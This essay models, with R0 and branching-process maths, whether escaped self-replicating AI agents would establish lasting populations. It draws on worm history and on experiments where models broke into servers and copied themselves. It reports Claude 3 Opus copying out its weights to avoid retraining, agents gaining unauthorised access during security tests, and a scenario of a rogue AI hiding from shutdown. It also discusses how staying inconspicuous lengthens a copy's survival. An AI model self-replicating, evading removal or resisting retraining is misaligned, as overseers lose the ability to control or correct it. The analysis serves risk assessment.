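The Witty worm, which spread across the Internet in March 2004 through a flaw in security software, may have started on enough machines to make chance extinction unlikely. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, tracked it with a network telescope, a large block of unused Internet addresses that receives a sample of the copies a worm sends at random. Earlier worms had started from a few machines and grown slowly at first, but the telescope detected 110 machines infected with Witty in the first ten seconds.

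Only about 12,000 machines on the Internet were vulnerable to the worm. Shannon and Moore calculated that one copy searching at random could not have found 110 of them so quickly, and concluded that the attacker had started with a list of targets or with machines already under control. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, traced the 110 machines to a single US military installation. They thought a list of targets was more likely, because the machines behaved like ordinary victims of the worm.

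With 110 independent founders, even a replicator with an R0 of 1.1 and constant rates would die out only about three times in 100,000. Witty's founders were not fully independent, because one network administrator might have been able to disconnect many of them at once.

Witty probably did not need to start from so many machines. An average infected machine sent 357 copies a second to random addresses, enough to reach a vulnerable machine about once every 17 minutes. Half of the infected machines had stopped after twelve hours, mainly because the worm damaged their disks. If machines stopped at a constant rate, an average one would have infected about 60 others, and *q*, the chance that a single founder's line dies out, would be below 2 per cent. But most machines had slower connections than average. A founder that sent 11 copies a second would have infected only about two others on average,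 and about a third of such founders would have infected none. Starting from many machines therefore removed a modest risk of extinction and let the worm skip the slow first stage of growth.

Errata Security (2014) disputes the seeded start, arguing that the attacker directly infected only two machines. Some of the vulnerable products monitored traffic to millions of addresses, and a copy of the worm sent to any of those addresses could infect them. The worm would have infected such machines almost immediately, even without a list of targets.

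Errata Security's main evidence is data that the worm carried by accident. Each machine infected directly by the attacker would have added a distinctive string of leftover bytes from its memory, and later copies would have preserved it. A hundred starting machines should have left a hundred strings, but Errata Security found two, and the machine that left one of them led to 95 per cent of the later infections.

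Kumar and colleagues had considered the monitoring explanation and rejected it, because many of the early machines sent out the worm before any copy had reached their own block of addresses. According to Errata Security, the army gave its monitoring machines addresses from one block but used them to watch networks elsewhere, which would answer this objection. The strings are hard to reconcile with a hundred starting machines, and anyone with a complete record of the traffic could check them.

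### Zoo and wild today

In 1999 the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev complained in *The WildList—Still Useful?* that the WildList's reporters were slow, passed on mostly new viruses and did not always send samples. By 2007 most researchers at an industry workshop thought the list no longer measured how well a product protected users, according to *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList* (2007). Landesman (2007) replied in *The wild WildList* that it was "more pertinent than ever". AV-Comparatives, which tests antivirus products, reports that companies liked the list partly because tests based on it were easy to pass.

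In the 1990s most known viruses never reached a user, but by 2007 most malware probably did. AV-Test's 2007 presentation on the WildList quotes a McAfee paper from that year that assumed the vast majority of malware was in the wild. Kaspersky, like McAfee an antivirus company, analyses hundreds of thousands of samples a day and warns that new malware may spread before anyone lists it.

Finding malware in the wild is weaker evidence of reproduction than it once was. Much malware today makes no copies of itself, so its R0 is zero, and it stays in circulation only because criminals keep reintroducing it. A boot virus that stayed common for years, by contrast, must have been replacing its losses by copying itself.

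The old distinction between zoo viruses and viruses in the wild is still useful for programs that copy themselves. The AI-driven worms that researchers have run on closed test networks count as zoo programs in the original sense, so we can't infer their R0 from their absence on users' machines.

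## What experiments on self-copying AI agents have measured

Several research groups have told AI agents to copy themselves and measured the fraction of attempts that succeeded, such as one in three. To work out whether a line of copies would die out, we would also need to know how many attempts each copy makes before somebody removes it. None of the experiments measured that number, though one allows a rough calculation of it.

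### Component tests and open machines

In April 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. It splits self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping that copy running for a long time. They concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they passed many of the parts and were improving quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models did well at obtaining computers but struggled to set up copies and keep their access. It does not claim that a model able to pass every part could carry out the whole sequence.

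A RepliBench score can be higher than a single copy's chance of succeeding on one try. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, but the score was the chance of at least one success in ten tries. A model that completes a task 7 per cent of the time has about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, while a copy with time for only one try has a 7 per cent chance.

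The first widely reported success came from Fudan University in China in December 2024. Researchers instructed two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's in 9 of 10, as Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports. With so few trials, the true rates could be from about 24 to 76 per cent for Meta's model and 60 to 98 per cent for Alibaba's. In a second Fudan study, which Air and colleagues summarise, a smaller model succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The agent in that study already had access to the machine where the copy would run, so the rate does not account for the difficulty of obtaining one.

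### Copying onto a machine the agent had to break into

Air and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested whether AI agents could break into a server and install a complete working copy of a model there. They mostly used Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. The number in each model's name is roughly how many billions of parameters, or weights, it has. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered test questions, whether or not it could make another copy.

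| Agent | Target | Working copies, refusals excluded | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | First | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | First | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | First | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Second | 10 of 114 (9%) | 10 of 114 (9%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Third | 6 of 94 (6%) | 6 of 421 (1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, installing Qwen3.5-122B | First | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
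| GPT-5.4, installing Qwen3.5-122B | First | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Leaving out runs in which a model refused the task makes sense for measuring ability, but those runs count as failures in an offspring distribution, because a copy that refuses makes no copy in that attempt. Refusal rates also varied too much for any single correction to be right. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 per cent of the time at the first target, never at the second and 78 per cent of the time at the third, and the wording of the task also affected how often it refused.

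Most failures came after the break-in. In the 94 runs at the third target without a refusal, agents gained full control of the server 90 times but produced a working copy only 6 times. Air and colleagues attribute such failures mostly to agents running out of working memory and to transfers that took too long. Better supporting software might fix both problems, so success rates could rise even if the models did not improve. The models have also improved. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36.

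The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 is its success rate at installing Qwen, not itself, because Claude's weights are not available to the agent. Any later copies would be Qwen models, with Qwen's much lower success rate, so the 81 per cent applies only to the founder's first step.

The runs against the second and third targets started from saved copies of machines where the previous step had worked, so their success rates apply only to lines that had already survived that far. A line of Qwen3.5-122B agents with one attempt at each of the three targets would get through all three about once in a thousand times, even without refusals.

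Air and colleagues also ran a live chain without saved copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada, and copies then appeared in turn on machines in the United States, Finland and India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the researchers stopped the chain while the last copy was still working. The run shows that a copy of a copy can copy itself again, but one chain is too little to estimate a success rate. No machine produced more than one new copy. If that were always true, R0 would be at most 1, and any chance of failure at each step would make extinction certain.

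The targets were easy because each had a single deliberate flaw, lacked the defences that companies normally use, and was named in the prompt.

### A week on a network of 33 machines

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues came closest to observing a population in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 preprint from the University of Toronto and other institutions. They built a worm that uses a language model to work out how to attack each machine it encounters. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it for seven days.

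The agents made 954 attempts. They correctly identified the target's weakness in 785, gained full control in 346 of those (44 per cent), and left a running copy in 306. The success rate per attempt was 32 per cent, nearly the same as Qwen3.6-27B's in the Palisade experiment. On average, a run ended with copies on 20.4 machines, and its longest chain of copies was 5.1 generations.

Guan and colleagues report the average as 20.4 ± 3.2. If the second figure is a standard deviation, every run must have reached at least eight machines, so none of the 15 single founders died out. That would be strong evidence of a high R0 if something had been removing copies, but nothing was. A founder that failed on one machine could also try others or return later, and it needed only one success within a week.

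Averaging the offspring per copy afterwards does not give R0 either. The founder and its 20.4 descendants made 20.4 copies, an average of 0.95 each. This average is just below 1 for any line with one founder, however fast it grows, because every copy except the founder is the offspring of another.

The rate of copying is more useful. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which implies that the copies in an average run were active for a combined 85 days or so. Each copy therefore made about 0.24 new copies a day on average, and at that rate it would need to last just over four days to replace itself. The rate for the first few copies must have been higher, because the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first, so each copy made fewer new ones as the population grew. The worm also infected the easy machines first, which left harder ones for later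 copies. R0 depends on the early rate, before the network begins to fill.

Even the early rate would be too high for most real networks. Every machine in the experiment had at least one exploitable weakness, all the machines could reach one another, and no defensive software was running. The agents also used a shared pool of processors for their reasoning, so a new copy did not have to get its own model running. Guan and colleagues tested that step separately, and it worked in about 22 of 32 attempts.

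### Television boxes and a model on another server

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of the AI company Anthropic examined whether AI models could spread across cheap household devices (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They suggest that small models may be only months away from being able to do this. Their evidence comes from separate tests of different parts of the process.

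In the test closest to full replication, an agent had to spread across eight emulated Android devices that the researchers had deliberately left open. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 was too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

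Under Crawley and Tanaka's definition, those installations were not copies of GLM-5.2, and they would count as additions to the population only if they could help add more. The whole group also depended on one server, so switching it off would presumably have stopped the spread everywhere at once. GLM-5.2 itself could therefore have had an R0 of zero despite the success on nearly every device.

Researchers also tested whether cheap hardware could run a capable model at all. A 26-billion-parameter model ran across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, though the researchers themselves had divided it among the boxes, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, Tom's Hardware reports, the model would need an estimated 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on new hardware, which works out to roughly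 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. A 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours.

At those speeds, a copy would take one to six days to set up one successor, so it would have to survive at least that long to produce any. The larger model would also have an Allee effect, because a copy cannot run until there are enough machines to hold it.

The 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the model's success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when it passed notes from one generation to the next. The first copies in a line would then have the worst chances, at the stage when chance extinction is most likely. A branching process with the same offspring distribution for all copies would overestimate the founder's chances if it used the success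 rate of copies that had inherited notes.

Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2's current ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Tom's Hardware notes that this projection relies on an index of general ability and does not address how slowly such models run on cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to take days to double.

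### From success per attempt to R0

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt produces a working copy, *a* the average number of attempts a copy makes per day, and *L* its average lifetime in days. If succeeding does not make a copy's removal more likely, then

$$R_0 = p \times a \times L.$$

The experiments measured *p* under favourable conditions. The table gives the number of attempts per lifetime, *a* × *L*, needed for R0 to reach 1. An R0 of 2 would need twice as many.

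| Experiment | Success per attempt (*p*) | Attempts per lifetime needed for R0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first target | 33% | 3.0 |
| Toronto worm | 32% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first target | 19% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second target | 9% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third target | 6% | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third target, counting refusals | 1.4% | 70 |

The success rate alone does not show whether R0 is above 1, because R0 also depends on how many attempts each copy makes. A copy that fails 19 times in 20 can still leave many offspring if it lasts for hundreds of attempts, while a copy with a 90 per cent success rate and only one attempt leaves an average of 0.9.

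As with the earlier worms, the extinction probability also depends on how evenly copies reproduce. If a third of all attempts succeed and copies make six attempts on average, R0 is 2. If every copy makes exactly six attempts and they succeed independently, *q* is 0.13. Under a constant removal rate, *q* is 0.50, as before. If a third of copies land where all six attempts work and the rest land where none do, *q* is 0.71. An experiment that measured only the share of successful attempts would give 33 per cent in all three cases.

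The Palisade runs do not show whether an agent that has failed once is more likely to fail again, because each run was a fresh attempt by a new agent against the same target. The Toronto worm retried difficult machines, and some attempts succeeded where earlier ones had failed. But its slowing growth suggests that the remaining machines were harder, and so that the chance of success varied between attempts.

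### Finding targets and staying unnoticed

The number of attempts depends first on finding suitable machines. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B needs two high-end graphics processors and about 119 gigabytes of storage, and few servers on the Internet have such processors. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are suitable, reachable and open to attack, but they did not test this. Researchers were able to estimate how often the Witty worm found a vulnerable machine, but nobody has the figures to do the same for AI agents.

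Estimates of how long an agent lasts are just as uncertain. Air and colleagues say that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a Qwen3.6-27B agent that lasted ten days would make 240 attempts and about 80 copies, if it never ran out of targets. An agent that lasted one hour would make one attempt and, on average, a third of a copy.

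The ten-day figure comes from ordinary intrusions, and copying a large model may be much easier to notice. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who took no part in the study, as saying that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new host would be very conspicuous. He also thought the results might look far less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, noting that large transfers are routine in organisations that work with AI models. Smaller models would also be less conspicuous. Nobody has yet released such an agent into a monitored test network and timed how long its copies lasted.

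### Copying without being told to

The researchers told the agents to copy themselves in all the full replication tests above. An escaped agent with no such instruction might never try, in which case *a* and R0 would both be zero however capable it was. Air and colleagues report that the UK institute behind RepliBench had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

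Some circumstances can prompt models to try to copy themselves. Air and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when their work put them under pressure and they had access to a cluster of computers. In another study, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. These tests record whether a model made an attempt in situations designed by researchers, and an escaped copy would face many other situations.

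An agent's inclination to replicate matters less if a person releases it on purpose. In the live chain from Canada to India, each agent passed the original prompt on to its copy, so the instruction to replicate spread along with the weights. However, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of its 421 runs against the third target, even with an explicit instruction.

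## Whether a handful of escaped AI copies would establish

For an escaped copy, the formula for R0 needs one more factor, because many attempts would not reach a machine that the copy could use:

$$R_0 = a \times p \times u \times L.$$

Here *u* is the share of attempts that reach a usable machine, one that the copy can access and that can run the model. The success rate *p* now covers only those attempts, and *a* and *L* are measured in hours instead of days. The experiments supplied usable machines, so *u* was close to 1.

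At one attempt an hour, a 6 per cent success rate and ten days' survival, R0 is 14.4 times *u*, the share of attempts that reach a usable machine. The population can therefore grow only if *u* is more than about 7 per cent. At a 33 per cent success rate, the threshold is about 1.3 per cent.

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per hour (*a*) | 1 | Assumed. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in the tests, but the search for a target would add time. |
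| Success per attempt (*p*) | 6% or 33% | Measured, on deliberately weak machines and leaving out refusals. |
| Share of attempts that reach a usable machine (*u*) | 1% to 10% | Assumed. Nobody has measured it. |
| Time before removal (*L*) | 1 or 10 days | Assumed. Ten days is the median time companies take to detect ordinary intrusions. |

If the removal rate is constant, a median of ten days implies a mean of about 14, which would raise R0 by 44 per cent. But copying a large model is probably easier to notice than an ordinary intrusion, so a mean of ten days may still be too long.

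The next table gives the chance that at least one founder's line establishes itself, with constant rates and independent founders.

| *p* (measured) | *u* (assumed) | Days before removal (assumed) | R0 | 1 founder | 5 founders | 20 founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 10 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | 7.5% | 10 | 1.08 | 7% | 32% | 79% |
| 6% | 10% | 10 | 1.44 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 33% | 1% | 10 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
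| 33% | 2% | 10 | 1.58 | 37% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 33% | 10% | 10 | 7.9 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 33% | 10% | 1 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For five founders, the chance of establishment is between 5 and 95 per cent only if R0 is between about 1.01 and 1.8. Our uncertainty about *u* alone spans a much wider range. So for most values of the inputs, five copies would almost certainly fail or almost certainly succeed, and we can't tell which from the available measurements.

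That uncertainty also limits what we can conclude from the number of founders. Suppose that *p* is 33 per cent, copies last ten days, and *u* is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. One founder then has a 29 per cent chance of establishing a population, and twenty founders have a 33 per cent chance. The extra founders hardly help because *u* is the same for all of them, and R0 is below 1 at two of its three possible values.

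If copies reproduced as unevenly as SARS cases did (a dispersion parameter *k* of 0.16), five founders with an R0 of 1.58 would establish about 45 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent. A few copies on neglected machines could make reproduction that uneven.

Palisade Research, which ran the experiments that gave the two success rates, also published a simulator of unrestricted spread. In it, Claude Opus could produce 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to Highload's *За 12 годин — 13 000 копій*, a Ukrainian news report. Doubling that fast, about every 53 minutes, requires plenty of usable machines and almost no removals. Palisade calls the figure an upper limit, not a realistic forecast. In the table, a population with an R0 of 1.44 would double about every 16 days, and one with an R0 of 7.9 about once a day.

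### When a few copies are too few

A model that needs a large machine has a lower *u*, but an Allee effect would require each copy to need something that only a larger group of copies can provide.

Splitting a model over many devices could have this effect. A copy spread over 15 television boxes, like the 26-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's test, would stop if it lost a box and had no spare. If each box lasted ten days on average, the first loss would come after about 16 hours on average. Setting up a successor would take at least 71 hours, and the chance of all 15 boxes lasting that long is only about 1 per cent. With five spare boxes, the copy would last about 83 hours on average. A large population could share a pool of spares, but a lone founder would have to collect its own. The boxes in the test were also on one local network, and Tom's Hardware points out that boxes scattered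 across the Internet would be considerably slower.

A smaller model would need fewer devices. The 9-billion-parameter model took an estimated 28 to 51 hours per set-up, so it could attempt about five to nine set-ups in ten days. For each copy to replace itself on average, between 12 and 21 per cent of those set-ups would have to produce copies that could do the same. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that such a network could keep growing if each device infected enough others, though more slowly than some conventional malware. For now, however, models small enough for cheap devices cannot reliably complete the whole process, and models that can are too large, according to Anthropic's comments in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

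Copies that rent computers have to earn enough to pay for them. As an invented example, suppose that each copy earns $60 a day and pays $50 for its machine, and that the group also needs one shared service costing $50 a day. Four copies together lose $10 a day, five break even and six make a profit, so the threshold is five copies. A smaller group would need savings to cover its losses until it grew.

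Irregular income is another risk, even without the shared service. Suppose a copy starts with enough money for ten days' rent and receives $600 at random times, once every ten days on average. On average it earns more than it spends, but there is a 37 per cent chance that no payment arrives in the first ten days. Even if it never spent anything on new copies, it would eventually run out of money about 73 per cent of the time.

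Any such threshold could greatly reduce a handful of copies' chance of establishing themselves. In the earlier example, a threshold at ten cut five founders' chance of success from 87 to 6 per cent.

Agents might not need powerful machines if they could spread without copying a model. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that weight files are very large and that some companies have begun to guard against their theft. It argues that an agent could instead spread by copying its instructions and memories while a company's model does the reasoning. Almost any computer could host such an agent, so *u* might be much higher. But all its copies would depend on the company running the model, which could cut them off together.

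### Shared failure and faster removal

Other shared weaknesses would also lower the chances in the table. If there is a 30 per cent chance that one flaw stops every copy, the chance that five founders establish falls from 90 to 63 per cent. Twenty founders with the same R0 would have at most a 70 per cent chance.

R0 is proportional to the average time a copy lasts, so removing copies sooner lowers it. With a 33 per cent success rate and a *u* of 10 per cent, R0 falls below 1 if copies last less than 30 hours on average. With a 6 per cent success rate and the same *u*, the limit is about seven days.

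The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked household devices that appeared in 2016, provides some evidence about how quickly infections can be removed. When Internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92 per cent of infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent without notification, according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, which cites Anthropic's study. If removal rates were constant, infections lasted about 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without. Quarantine would therefore reduce R0 to below 1 if it was less than about 1.9 without quarantine. Quarantine might work better against AI copies that had to send large files, because their traffic would be very easy to detect, according to Tom's Hardware. An agent that noticed the quarantine and moved would be harder to remove than Mirai was.

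### Many escapes instead of one

A low chance of establishment offers little reassurance if escapes are frequent. If each escape independently has a 5 per cent chance of founding a lasting population, the chance that at least one of twenty does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

After fourteen escapes the chance is already above one half.

The result depends on whether the 5 per cent describes luck that differs from one escape to the next, such as which machine a copy reaches, or our doubt about whether current models could sustain themselves anywhere. If there is only a 5 per cent chance that they could, twenty escapes have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing a lasting population. The true figure probably lies between that and the 64 per cent expected if the escapes were independent, because they would share some conditions and not others. Models also change, so failures with older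 models would be weak evidence about newer ones.

Nobody has counted escapes in this sense, but Anthropic has counted a less serious kind of event. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the review initially found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. At that rate, about one run in 47,000, a million runs would produce about 21 such incidents.

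### Where agents break the model

Unlike viruses and beetles, AI agents might be able to choose how often to reproduce. An agent that tried to copy itself a tenth as often but lasted ten times as long would have the same R0, though its population would grow more slowly. Copying less often would help it establish if this made it inconspicuous enough to last much longer than that.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., in which the players shut down AI worldwide in response to an obviously rogue AI. The shutdown took a few months, during which a copy of the AI hid on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably defeat them. The exercise illustrates how delay can matter, but it is not evidence that present agents could do the same, because the players assumed that the hidden AI was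 superintelligent.

Agents can also learn and pass notes on to their copies. If inherited notes raised a copy's overall success in the same proportion as they raised the 9-billion-parameter model's success at set-up, a founder that made 0.9 copies on average would have descendants that each made 1.2 to 1.7 on average. With constant rates and a later average of 1.5, the founder's line would have about a 23 per cent chance of lasting. If the average stayed at 0.9, extinction would be certain. An R0 measured from first-generation copies could therefore be misleadingly low.

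Agents may cooperate, for example by sharing warnings, machines or money, in which case their lines of descent would not be independent. In a discussion of the Toronto worm in *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Clark suggests that many copies trying repeatedly can make an unreliable process resilient. A branching process already allows for the attempts that each additional copy adds. Cooperation changes the calculation only if a copy does better because others exist, which would be an Allee effect.

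People may help agents too. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents than about AI running wild. A person who keeps releasing new copies can maintain a population even if R0 is below 1. With an R0 of 0.8 and a mean lifetime of ten days, releasing five new copies a day would keep about 250 running on average. That population would not be self-sustaining and would die out after the person stopped.

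Finally, agents might buy computing power instead of breaking into machines. Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describing a system that rents hardware from an outside provider so that its developer can no longer switch it off. Such an agent would not need to find vulnerable machines, and *u* would depend on how many suppliers accepted it as a customer. A copy that earned just enough to pay its rent and replace itself when shut down would have the equivalent of an R0 of 1.

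*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication by sufficiently capable agents. It estimated that agents that captured 5 per cent of the market for one type of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the invented rent of $50 a day, $200 million would pay for about 11,000 machines for a year. But this describes a population already earning on a large scale, and a few founders would first have to reach that scale. The threat model's writers also disagreed about how important it was.

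Criminals already steal computing power on a large scale. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports incidents in 2026 in which they ran up bills of more than $100,000 a day on victims' cloud and AI accounts. In the worst cases, losses reached $1 million before anyone stopped them, which would be about ten days of use at $100,000 a day. Stolen access can therefore provide a lot of computing, but only briefly unless the thief keeps finding new accounts.

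### The break-ins of 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full control of one system, according to Sharma. They did this from OpenAI's machines. No public account describes an agent setting up a working copy of its model on Hugging Face's computers, so the break-in introduced no founders in the sense used here. Sharma also notes that the 2026 incidents mostly happened during security tests and were not independent attacks launched by AI systems in the wild.

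A full escape would require at least one working copy on machines outside the developer's control. For the population to sustain itself, the copies would also have to replace their losses without anyone restarting them. The break-ins show that agents can sometimes gain access to real systems, which is one part of *p*, but they provide almost no information about *L*, the time before removal.

Some researchers object to describing these incidents as AI going rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Boston 25 News that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that its security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face attack negligence. Even if they are right about the cause, negligence could lead to a full escape.

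In November 2026, TechRadar reported that Google had spotted criminals using software that found and exploited security flaws by itself. The software used both cloud-based and locally run AI models, and its operator appeared to choose the targets. Google said that such tools currently sacrifice stealth for speed. In the formula, that would mean a high *a* and a short *L*.

As of December 2026 there was no public report of a self-sustaining population of AI agents. Anthropic's researchers wrote in October that there was not yet a full rogue replicator. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence against a large, fast-growing population, which would be hard to miss, but much weaker evidence against a few hidden copies or small introductions that died out unnoticed.

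### What the experts dispute

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, thinks the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* contrasts his warning with that of the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". They disagree mainly about *u* and *L*, which Palisade did not measure. O'Reilly also objects that copying a large model would be conspicuous, which is a stronger objection for well-monitored companies than for household devices that nobody watches.

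Anthropic's concern is about those devices. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the Internet within six to twelve months. The following month Zhou and Freeman claimed more narrowly that small replicators would be hard to shut down because they would have no central point to switch off. They described their replication test result as an upper bound on real-world success.

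*Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, spoke of "vendor exaggeration". Anthropic sells AI models and may benefit from making them sound powerful. That is a good reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't show which of its measurements, if any, are wrong. Martin's complaint applies more to the forecasts than to the experiments, whose limits Anthropic published. Jessica Ji, a researcher quoted in the same article, described the likelihood as neither zero nor guaranteed.

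*What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Michael Bailey, a security researcher, regards the threat as real but not new and thinks AI mainly changes the economics of such attacks. Existing botnets support his view that the threat is real but not new, since they show that small programs can already spread widely on poorly protected hardware. Kimwolf, a recent botnet, infected more than two million devices, mostly Android television boxes. AI could make malware easier to adapt to unfamiliar devices, which would raise *u*, but carrying a model would slow copying and lower *a*.

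Tom's Hardware doubts that a network of this kind would be worth much even if it became established. Anthropic estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with the combined capacity of about 40 high-end data-centre processors of an earlier generation. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take a single agent about 6,300 years, but a growing population would divide that work. Growing from one copy to 133,000 would take 17 doublings, or about 12 weeks at one doubling every five days. The comparison with data-centre processors is the stronger objection, because it suggests that such a population could be hard to remove and still have very little computing power.
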